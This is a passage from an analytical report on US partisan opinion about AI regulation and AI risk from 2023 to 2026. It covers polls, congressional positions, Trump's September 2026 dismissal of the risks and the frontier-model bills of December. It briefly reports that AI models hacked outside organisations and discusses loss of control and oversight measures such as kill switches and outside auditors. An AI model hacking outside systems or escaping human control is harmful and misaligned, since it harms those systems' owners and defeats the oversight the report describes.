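| Democrats, February–March 2026 | 77% | 13% | 9% |
| Republicans, February–March 2026 | 53% | 38% | 7% |
| Democrats, June–July 2026 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Republicans, June–July 2026 | 58% | 31% | 9% |

Hardly anyone in either party thought the government had done too much. The parties disagreed about whether it had done enough, and by 2026 Trump was running it. Depending on whether they trusted his administration, a Republican and a Democrat who each wanted the same rules as in 2024 might now answer "about right" and "too little". Pew had asked about fears for the future, whereas Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, so some of the apparent widening of the partisan gap probably reflects feelings about Trump.

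Republican governors and legislators defended the states' right to regulate AI before the Senate's 99–1 vote, but only 15% of Republicans in Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adults wanted state governments to take the lead, the same share as among Democrats. Another 47% of Republicans preferred the federal government, and 37% were unsure. When Fox News offered voters more choices in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Voters don't seem to have firm views on who should regulate AI, so a senator who traded state powers for federal safety rules would probably offend officials more than the public.

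Republican voters moved against their president's position on data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 39% to 54%, and Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Most of the same people answered both surveys, so chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the increases. Party cues evidently have limited influence when an issue affects people's own neighbourhoods. This may not predict how people would respond to a cue about a remote danger such as loss of control over AI.

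### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Republicans and Democrats switched positions most clearly on trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the August 2024 survey with one of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Both times, Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the share with not too much confidence or none.

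| | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, August 2024 | 70% | 54% | +16 |
| Government, February 2026 | 61% | 74% | −13 |
| Companies, August 2024 | 60% | 59% | +1 |
| Companies, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | −12 |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on government swung by 29 points, twice as much as the gap on general concern. Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, so the most likely explanation is that people were judging the president, as in Zaller's example of the federal deficit.

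The reversal had happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. These gaps of around 20 points are far larger than the survey's overall margin of error, which Mahoning Matters gave as 1.9 points. Majorities in both parties distrusted China's ability to regulate AI. The Democrats' preference for the EU was reasonable, because the EU had a binding AI law and the United States did not. But few Americans would have read that law, and Vance had attacked European AI rules in Paris a month earlier, so partisanship may also have influenced the answers.

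Low trust in the government can be mistaken for opposition to AI rules. In February 2026, three-quarters of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, but in Annenberg's survey at about the same time, a similar share of Democrats said it had done too little.

### The campaign or Trump's return to office

Pew also asked its question about general concern in August 2024, at the height of the campaign, but its chapter on the results breaks down the answers by gender, not by party. The published comparison of the parties therefore jumps from August 2023 to June 2025 and does not show whether Republicans had already become less worried by August 2024. Overall concern was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, and SSRS (2026) reports 52% for June 2026. Because the overall figure hardly changed while the parties moved in opposite directions, it cannot show when they moved.

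In mid-August 2024, Republican voters trusted AI companies about as much as Democrats did, with the two parties' figures at 60% and 59%. By then Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz had all endorsed Trump, and the Republican platform had promised to free AI from Biden's order. The similar figures are indirect evidence, but they suggest that the campaign had not yet led Republican voters to see AI companies as allies. The 12-point gap opened at some point in the next eighteen months, a period that includes the last eleven weeks of the campaign but also Trump's inauguration, Vance's speech and a year of close dealings between the White House and the industry.

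During the campaign, Pew Research Center found that 57% of adults were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread fake information about the candidates. The shares were nearly identical among Republicans and Democrats. Trump had complained about deepfakes himself, so his supporters had no cue from him to dismiss that danger.

The timing of the change in trust therefore fits Trump's return to office better than the campaign, but the two explanations cannot be separated for general concern. The group of people who identified as Republicans also changed between 2023 and 2025. If Trump's campaign attracted voters who liked AI, the party's average concern would have fallen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew could check this by following individuals, since it interviews many of its panel members repeatedly.

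### Opinion after the September 2026 clash

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, and Trump rejected the idea. Voters had seldom received such a clear party cue on AI. The available before-and-after figures are suggestive, though they come from different pollsters. In a survey of 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. In another YouGov (2026) survey three weeks later, the figures were 66% and 71%.

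The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans held that view. The Democratic figure was close to what YouGov had found in the spring, so the gap widened almost entirely because of a drop among Republicans. We would expect this if Republicans had heard Trump and adjusted their answers. However, YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its online panel, while AP-NORC recruits by random sampling, and such differences can shift results by several points. The Republican drop looks too large to be explained by method alone, but only a second AP-NORC survey or a third from YouGov could confirm that.

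Republicans who did not say AI was moving too fast were still concerned about its dangers. About eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Among other priorities, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about harm to the environment.

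About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. Many Republicans may therefore have disliked his record without thinking Democrats would do better.

### How the wording changes the answers

Voters' answers to poll questions about China depend on what they would have to give up. In the July 2024 poll, voters preferred protecting Americans from AI to staying ahead of China by 15 points. The AI Policy Institute then asked them to choose between more secure models that would keep advanced AI from China and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Voters chose the more secure models by 43 points. The results differ because the tradeoffs differed, not because voters had become more hawkish. The first question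 made them choose between safety and the race with China, while the second paired security with keeping AI from China and set both against free speech, which voters valued less.

Fox News asked voters to choose between a "careful approach" and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including a majority of Republicans. Politico's respondents split when the question said that slowing down might mean the United States fell behind, an explicit drawback, whereas Fox's careful option sounded as if it had none. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll and Trump's voters in the Politico poll cared more than others about competing with China. Fewer people seem to be put off when the drawback is described as slower innovation and China isn't named. In a March 2025 survey reported in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025),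 voters preferred strict rules that might slow innovation to fewer rules that might increase risk by 62% to 20%.

Naming Trump in a question about AI regulation pushes respondents towards the extremes. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, 15% trusted "the Trump Administration" "a great deal" to regulate AI in a way that protected the public and 39% trusted it "not at all", a total of 54% at the two ends of the scale. When Pew asked about "the U.S. government" two months later, 1% had a great deal of confidence and 26% had none, a total of 27%. The scales and samples differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of the doubling.

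The word "regulation" may also cost some Republican support. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About 45% of the adults in Pew's 2026 survey were Republicans or leaned that way. If Quinnipiac's sample had a similar make-up, and every one of the 14% who opposed the idea or had no opinion was a Republican, the share of Republicans in favour would still be

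(45 − 14) ÷ 45 ≈ 69%.

That minimum is higher than the 58% of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of the difference must come from asking about a proposal instead of the government's record. Still, politicians seeking Republican votes would do well to talk about safety standards.

The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the question does. When Fox News asked voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC let people answer "neither", and that was the most common response, so the Fox News result may make party loyalties on AI look firmer than they are.

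Two of these pollsters had a stake in the subject. The AI Policy Institute wants action on AI risk, and the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Their choice of questions probably inflates support for strict rules. It should distort the gap between the parties less, because a leading question tends to push Republicans and Democrats in the same direction unless it names a politician. Independent pollsters had similar main findings: majorities in both parties want more regulation, and few people want none.

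### Testing a party cue directly

To learn whether a party cue changes opinion on AI, a pollster would have to assign the cue at random. Half the respondents would read a proposal, such as mandatory testing of frontier models, with no name attached. The other half would read the same proposal and be told that Trump, or Democrats in Congress, supported it. Any difference in support between the two groups beyond sampling error would then be the effect of the cue. The experiment with a politician's letter worked in roughly this way for other policies.

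The published results of the polls described above do not include that comparison for AI, so they do not answer the question. The July 2024 survey comes closest. Trump's and Biden's voters differed by 1 point on the strictest approach to AI, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 20 points on repealing Biden's order. These results do not show that Biden's name caused the larger gap, because the order also contained provisions on equity and workers' rights that Republicans might have disliked under any president, and because the same people answered both questions.

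In its spring 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on various issues. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about the same", and the Miami Herald reported that the parties were closer to agreement on this than on several other subjects. However, the other 78% of each party could have given opposite answers. All respondents also saw both politicians' names, so there was no comparison group to show whether the names affected the answers.

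A proper experiment would not need to be very large. With 500 Republicans in each half, the margin of error on the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a strong cue. The researchers could even test Trump's influence in both directions without misleading anyone, because in 2026 he asked AI companies to let the government test their models and also rejected calls to slow them down.

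## How elected officials divided by party

Republican politicians heard the same mixed signals from Trump as Republican voters did, and had more reason to follow them because his endorsement can decide a primary. By mid-2026, Republicans and Democrats in Congress clearly disagreed about AI, mainly about the rules for it. There is much less evidence that they disagreed about how dangerous it is.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

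The best early evidence comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 in May and June 2023, after it. The table gives the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

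| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |

Republicans were less keen on regulation both times, but they moved from minority to majority support within about a year, and the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. If about 200 officials from each party answered each time, the margin of error on that narrowing would be

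1.96 × √((0.43 × 0.57 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 200) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points. The gap therefore probably did shrink, though perhaps by much less than half. The Republican rise of 25 points is too large to be chance.

Republican officials who watched AI improve moved towards regulation when they had no clear cue from their party. Biden had not yet signed his AI order, and Trump had not yet attacked it. These officials were not simply trusting their own side to write the rules, because the president was a Democrat.

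The officials also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37% of all the officials expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation over the coming decades, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about most of AI's likely effects. They differed more over policy, with Democrats more favourable to a long list of measures, from stronger antitrust rules to regulation that would make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". Hatz and colleagues concluded that party shaped officials' policy preferences more than their expectations.

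The survey is useful evidence about the two parties in 2023, but it does not settle what officials thought about AI risk. Most of the effects it covered were everyday harms such as lost jobs and weaker data security. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. Once party leaders take a side, people easily give up opinions on issues they know little about and do not expect to handle.

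Three of the four researchers had posts at GovAI, the British nonprofit that Ted Cruz later accused of left-wing influence on American policy. The surveys' wording might have raised support a little, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. But the wording was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the Republican rise. The larger weakness is that the surveys stopped in June 2023, so they cannot show whether most Republican local officials still wanted regulation after their party promised to repeal Biden's order.

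### The House task force of 2024

In Congress, members of both parties kept working together through the campaign. House leaders appointed an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in 2024, and at the end of the year it published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, by NOTUS's count. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said "all 24 of us co-sponsored" the recommendations and remembered the work as "a really fun experience".

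The document came out after Trump had won the election. Twelve House Republicans put their names to its proposals on AI, five months after their party had adopted its two sentences on the subject. This is evidence against the idea that the campaign alone ended cooperation in Congress. But recommendations are easier to agree on than a law, because nobody has to settle the size of fines or whether California may keep its own rules.

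Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress" and that much of the earlier bipartisanship "ground to a halt". Vince Fong, a California Republican, considered Trump just as influential but approved of his influence, calling him "the strongest voice" on why America needs to lead in AI.

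### How NOTUS classified Congress

Carmines and Stimson measured the parties' positions on race from roll-call votes. Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because Congress has held few recorded votes on it and the best-known ones were nearly unanimous. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, and the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including fake ones.

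Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, used members' statements and the bills they had proposed to classify their views on AI. In June 2026 she reported that she had found enough material to classify 256 senators and representatives as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and less than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and less than 15% were positive.

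Two years earlier, Mehlman and Perault had found that attitudes to AI rules cut across both parties. A member's party had since become a fairly good guide, at least among members who had said something about AI. Those 256 were 48% of Congress, and members with strong views are probably more likely to speak up, so the whole of Congress may be less divided than the figures suggest. (The party totals that NOTUS printed, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents, add up to 255.)

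Mathur called her method "inherently subjective" and asked every member whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so for most of the 256 the label rests on her own reading. The replies also changed the results. She had first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, and moved them to the mixed group after anxious messages from their staff. If 60% of 134 Democrats ended up as critical, the original share was about

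(0.60 × 134 + 12) ÷ 134 ≈ 69%.

Before the objections, then, Democrats looked about as critical of AI as Republicans looked positive.

Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of those who shifted. He had warned at a roundtable that without a proper response to AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". When Mathur told him he was in the critical group, he sent a statement that praised "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. Both statements may be sincere, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NOTUS that AI money in the elections "obviously affects members of Congress". That would give a politician some reason to avoid being labeled "critical".

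Only one Republican office asked for a change, and its staffer wanted to make clear that the member was very positive about AI, not mixed. So in mid-2026 Republicans were comfortable being for AI, while many Democrats did not want to be known as against it. AI had become more of a partisan issue among Republicans than among Democrats.

The labels also measured attitudes to AI in general, which are a poor guide to views on AI risk. Mathur counted sponsorship of the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state AI rules, as a sign that a member was critical. Mathur gave Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as an example of a positive attitude because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. A senator could want both new power stations for data centres and government tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. By these criteria, the first view would count as positive and the second might count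 as critical.

Republicans mostly talked about the size of government and competition with China. Tom McClintock of California wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better." Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue". None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, and none of those she quoted argued that advanced AI was safe. Their statements are evidence of a party position on regulation, but most of these members had not yet had to say much about catastrophic risk.

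### The dispute of September 2026

Elected officials had to say more about AI risk in September 2026. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

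On Saturday 12 September, after reports that AI models had hacked outside organisations, Dario Amodei published an essay that called on companies and governments to slow the pace at which AI becomes more capable. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that others could use them for bioterrorism. He also called for international cooperation and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, tracking their safety practices and reporting incidents. He said Anthropic would take these steps whether or not others did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk wrote that they shared his concerns, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 for safety reasons.

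The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "negative forces", which he did not name, were exaggerating the danger, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He still accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By Monday he had hardened his position, calling the risks a "hoax" and describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

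Unlike Trump, David Sacks did not deny the danger. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote to Altman and Amodei, and told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He objected to their asking anyone's permission, and suggested they were worried about lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for the country to "slow down the pace of development". Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already said on CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The House left for recess that week as planned.

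The Democrats' request was easy to make because they were in the minority and could not set the House's calendar, and seven weeks before an election they had something to gain from a refusal. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that extra weeks in September would produce a law, and he may have been right, since neither party had settled on a plan. But before the House left, Johnson evidently found time for it to pass a bill on the power costs of data centres, an AI problem that voters saw on their electricity bills.

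### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, contradicted the president on the day of the "hoax" post. He told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" and said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he wanted a "light touch" and complained about people who dwell on the worst case. Still, the bill he was preparing with Amy Klobuchar would have put developers of frontier models under federal oversight. His remarks matter more than a rank-and-file dissenter's because he had a say over which bills reached the floor.

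More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems might become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us".

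Tillis was retiring and could speak freely. The remarks of Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey are better evidence, because both usually sided with Trump. Norman did not think the concerns were a hoax, and Van Drew said lawmakers should not be "cavalier" about them.

The dozen or so Republicans were only about 5% of the roughly 270 in Congress. Reporters also look for disagreement, and a member who agreed with Trump would have been less newsworthy. Other Republicans dismissed the warnings as self-interested, and *GOP lawmakers smell something else behind Big Tech's AI doomsday warnings* (Elkind, 2026) described the party as divided. Kight and colleagues found that the alarm in Congress was "mostly on the Democratic side". Still, the interviews show that a Republican could say on the record, seven weeks before an election, that the president was wrong about AI, which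 few had been willing to do on other subjects.

Talks on a federal AI law had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold reported, less than three weeks after the first report had suggested that a bill might be days away. Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their party lunch on 15 September, several of them told Roll Call. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

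Trump's posts probably contributed to that change, since Republican leaders would have had to pass a bill he had just called unnecessary. But the senators also had little time left and had disagreed about state laws since the summer. It is unclear whether the bill would have survived without his opposition.

### Disagreement about the danger or about the rules

The September statements are the best available evidence on whether officials disagree about the danger itself, because journalists asked many officials about it directly. Their answers can be compared with their views on who should deal with it.

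| | On the danger | On who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | A "hoax" | The president, with powers he already has |
| Johnson | Rejects the idea that everyone will "be dead in 10 years" | Mainly the companies, though Congress "may need to do something" |
| Thune | "Potential consequential risks" | Congress, with a "light touch" |
| Tillis | "A real thing" | The industry first, with some of its rules later written into law |
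| Kennedy | AI might stop working for humans | Congress, by requiring a kill switch |
| Hawley | AI might escape human control | The Energy Department, through a compulsory testing programme |
| Jeffries | Possible catastrophe | The industry should slow down, and Congress should act |

Only Trump flatly denied the danger. Johnson defended him by narrowing "hoax" to mean only predictions that everyone would soon die. Like Jeffries, the other Republicans in the table accepted that the danger was real, but they disagreed about whether Congress, the industry or the Energy Department should lead the response. Hatz and colleagues had found much the same pattern among local officials in 2023, when Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies.

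The two parties may still disagree about AI risk. A person who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 20% chance can both say that they take it seriously, but they would reasonably accept very different sacrifices to prevent it. How dangerous people think AI is also affects who they think should act. Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-police", which is easier to believe if one expects the worst outcome to be a data breach. A senator also risks little by expressing concern about a bill that will not reach the floor.

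Officials who agreed on the chance of disaster and on which agency should test the models could still disagree about how much of America's lead over China to give up. Thune wanted to reduce the more advanced threats, but said in the same conversation that the country was in a race. Jeffries was willing to slow down.

A short, confidential survey could separate these questions by asking members of Congress how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and how long a delay they would accept. If Republicans and Democrats answered the first question similarly but the other two differently, the division would be about rules. The September interviews suggest this, but they cover too few Republicans to be sure.

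### Trump's task force and the December bills

Trump's actions in the following weeks fit a dispute over who should be in control better than they fit his claim of a hoax. On 29 September, the day he had six companies sign his accord, he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

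Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). By early December the force had given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's practice as, in effect, approval of models before release. The administration would have had little reason to demand audits if it believed the risks were invented. It may have set the terms itself to keep control of AI away from Congress, since a president can relax such demands whenever he likes.

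*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) noted that AI was rarely the main issue in the elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. But members of the outgoing Congress immediately began to publish stronger bills. At the start of December, there were three serious bills on frontier models.

| | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
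|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast models become more capable |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence, without which no advanced model could be released |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

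All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest, and the first to deal directly with AI systems that improve themselves. It would let officials require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their research. Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They say the act's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers might release several generations of models in that time.

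The December bills have fewer Republican sponsors than the earlier ones did. In July the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican among the five lead sponsors of the three bills. One likely reason is that none of the bills would override stronger state rules, as Cruz and other Republicans had wanted in exchange for federal ones. Democrats may also have felt less need to compromise once they had won.

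Maloy is an exception because she supported the bill with the strictest testing. She represents Utah, whose Republican governor had insisted that states should lead on AI policy. A Republican from such a state might find it easier to accept federal evaluators than to give up the state's own powers. If so, some of the Republican opposition to safety bills has been about which level of government should hold power.

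Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the House kill-switch bill, argued in an article that week (summarised by Hashim and colleagues) that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Moran and his fellow lawmakers may soon have to vote on such safeguards. Recorded votes on the December bills, or on versions of them in the new Congress, would show how many Republicans will support a binding safety rule that the president opposes.

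## Did partisanship lower attention to AI risk?

If making AI risk a party issue during the campaign lowered attention to it, attention should have fallen after Republicans adopted their platform in July 2024. It should have fallen more among Republicans, because their party had promised to repeal the main safety rule. Attention should also have stayed low while the parties remained divided.

### AI in the 2024 campaign

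Voters paid so little attention to AI before July 2024 that the campaign could hardly have lowered it. According to Fortune, AI was not yet a top concern for voters that month. In September 2024, Gallup asked voters how much 22 issues, from the economy to transgender rights, mattered to their choice of president. AI was not among them, nor was it on Pew's list of ten issues published the same month. Pollsters have room for only a few issues and tend to choose those they expect people to care about, so the omissions are a sign that AI mattered little in the election.

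A poll that did include AI would have struggled to detect a fall. Suppose 1% of voters had named AI as the country's biggest issue in June 2024 and 0.5% had named it in September. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on the change would be

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000 + 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0076,

or about 0.8 points, which is more than the fall itself. Attention could have halved without an ordinary poll showing it.

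The candidates gave voters little reason to think about AI risk. Fortune found one mention of AI in Trump's 92-minute convention speech, where he said it would need twice the electricity then available in the country. In their September debate, Harris talked about winning a race in AI. Both candidates' advertisements were mostly about the economy, immigration, abortion and crime. Party cues can only affect people who hear them, and a voter could easily have followed the whole 2024 campaign without hearing that the parties disagreed about AI.

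Search and news volume would not measure attention to AI risk very well. Google publishes search interest as an index, with the busiest period set at 100, and many people who search for "AI" are looking for a chatbot. In the news, stories about technology shares and new products would far outnumber those about loss of control. A better measure would count only stories that mention AI together with extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. Researchers could then compare conservative and liberal outlets before and after July 2024.

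### Issue rankings in 2026

By 2026 pollsters were asking about AI as an election issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters, while Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) and Pew Research Center asked voters themselves. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported results from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults and a Gallup survey of registered voters.

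| Month in 2026 | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Voters' three most important issues, according to congressional staff | 6%, including data centres | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |
| June | Biggest issue facing the country (Echelon Insights) | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| July | The one issue candidates should talk about (Pew) | Below 4% | The economy, 29% |
| October | Among the most important issues for the respondent's vote (AP-NORC) | 35% | The economy, 85% |
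| October | Extremely important to the respondent's vote (Gallup) | 30%, for data centre construction | The situation in Iran, 47% |

AI did not leap from 1% in June to 35% in October, because the questions were different. People in the AP-NORC poll could name several issues. Adding the shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI gives

0.85 + 0.84 + 0.69 + 0.64 + 0.35 = 3.37,

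so the average respondent placed more than three of these five among the most important. Naming AI in that poll cost nothing, whereas in June it meant passing over the cost of living. Echelon Insights also asked for a second choice, and another 3% named AI. About a third of Americans therefore thought AI mattered to their vote in 2026, but very few put it first.

Voters expressed similar priorities at the election. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). All other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI, shared the remaining 30% or so. In October, 84% of registered voters had called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

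It is harder to tell whether Republicans paid less attention to AI than Democrats did. In Punchbowl's survey, 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, but this is a small difference in what staff believed about voters. Voters' own ratings are hard to compare because Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). For example, if Democrats rated AI 10 points higher than Republicans did but rated the average issue 8 points higher, only 2 points of the gap would be specific to AI.

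A gap in 2026 would also be weak evidence of the campaign's effect without figures from before the campaign, and the 2024 election rankings from Gallup and Pew can't provide those figures.

### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Much of the attention AI received in 2026 was about data centres. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In late October, 52% of the 3,915 likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) thought new data centres were bad for the country, while 26% thought they were good. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

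Politicians responded to public concern about data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had encouraged them, ordered a moratorium before the election. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a pause in construction. Leubsdorf (2026) cited both men in *Trump's adamant AI stance* and wrote that data centres were rivalling inflation and the Iran war as issues in the midterms. Nationally, that was an exaggeration, since Gallup's figure for Iran was 17 points higher than its figure for data centres, and the economy ranked above both.

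The issue also did not change most Republicans' votes. CBS News found that most of them opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates. In Ohio, people who opposed local data centres voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked anger over data centres to Democratic victories. This is plausible, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so an exit poll cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

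Fear for jobs was growing too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in September 2026 worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or climate change. Worries about children and chatbots are harder to trace because the rankings include them, if at all, under AI in general.

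None of these concerns requires a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were concerned about human survival and 72% opposed a data centre in their community, yet Abbott and Rogers changed their positions over data centres. A politician could learn more about what might lose votes in November from a crowded planning meeting than from a poll about extinction.

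Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. But worry about people misusing AI could cover both everyday harms, such as telephone fraud, and AI risk, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon. Pollsters could ask about the two separately, including how much each matters to people's votes as well as how much it worries them.

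Data centres offer some support for the idea that partisanship lowers attention. People in both parties opposed them, and they became a major issue. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the year. Party leaders disagreed about catastrophic risk, and few voters ranked it first. But data centres are visible from the road, noisy and linked to electricity bills, while a loss of control over AI has never happened on a large scale. Voters would probably have cared more about data centres than about catastrophic risk even if Trump and the Democrats had agreed on everything else.

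### Lobbying in early 2024

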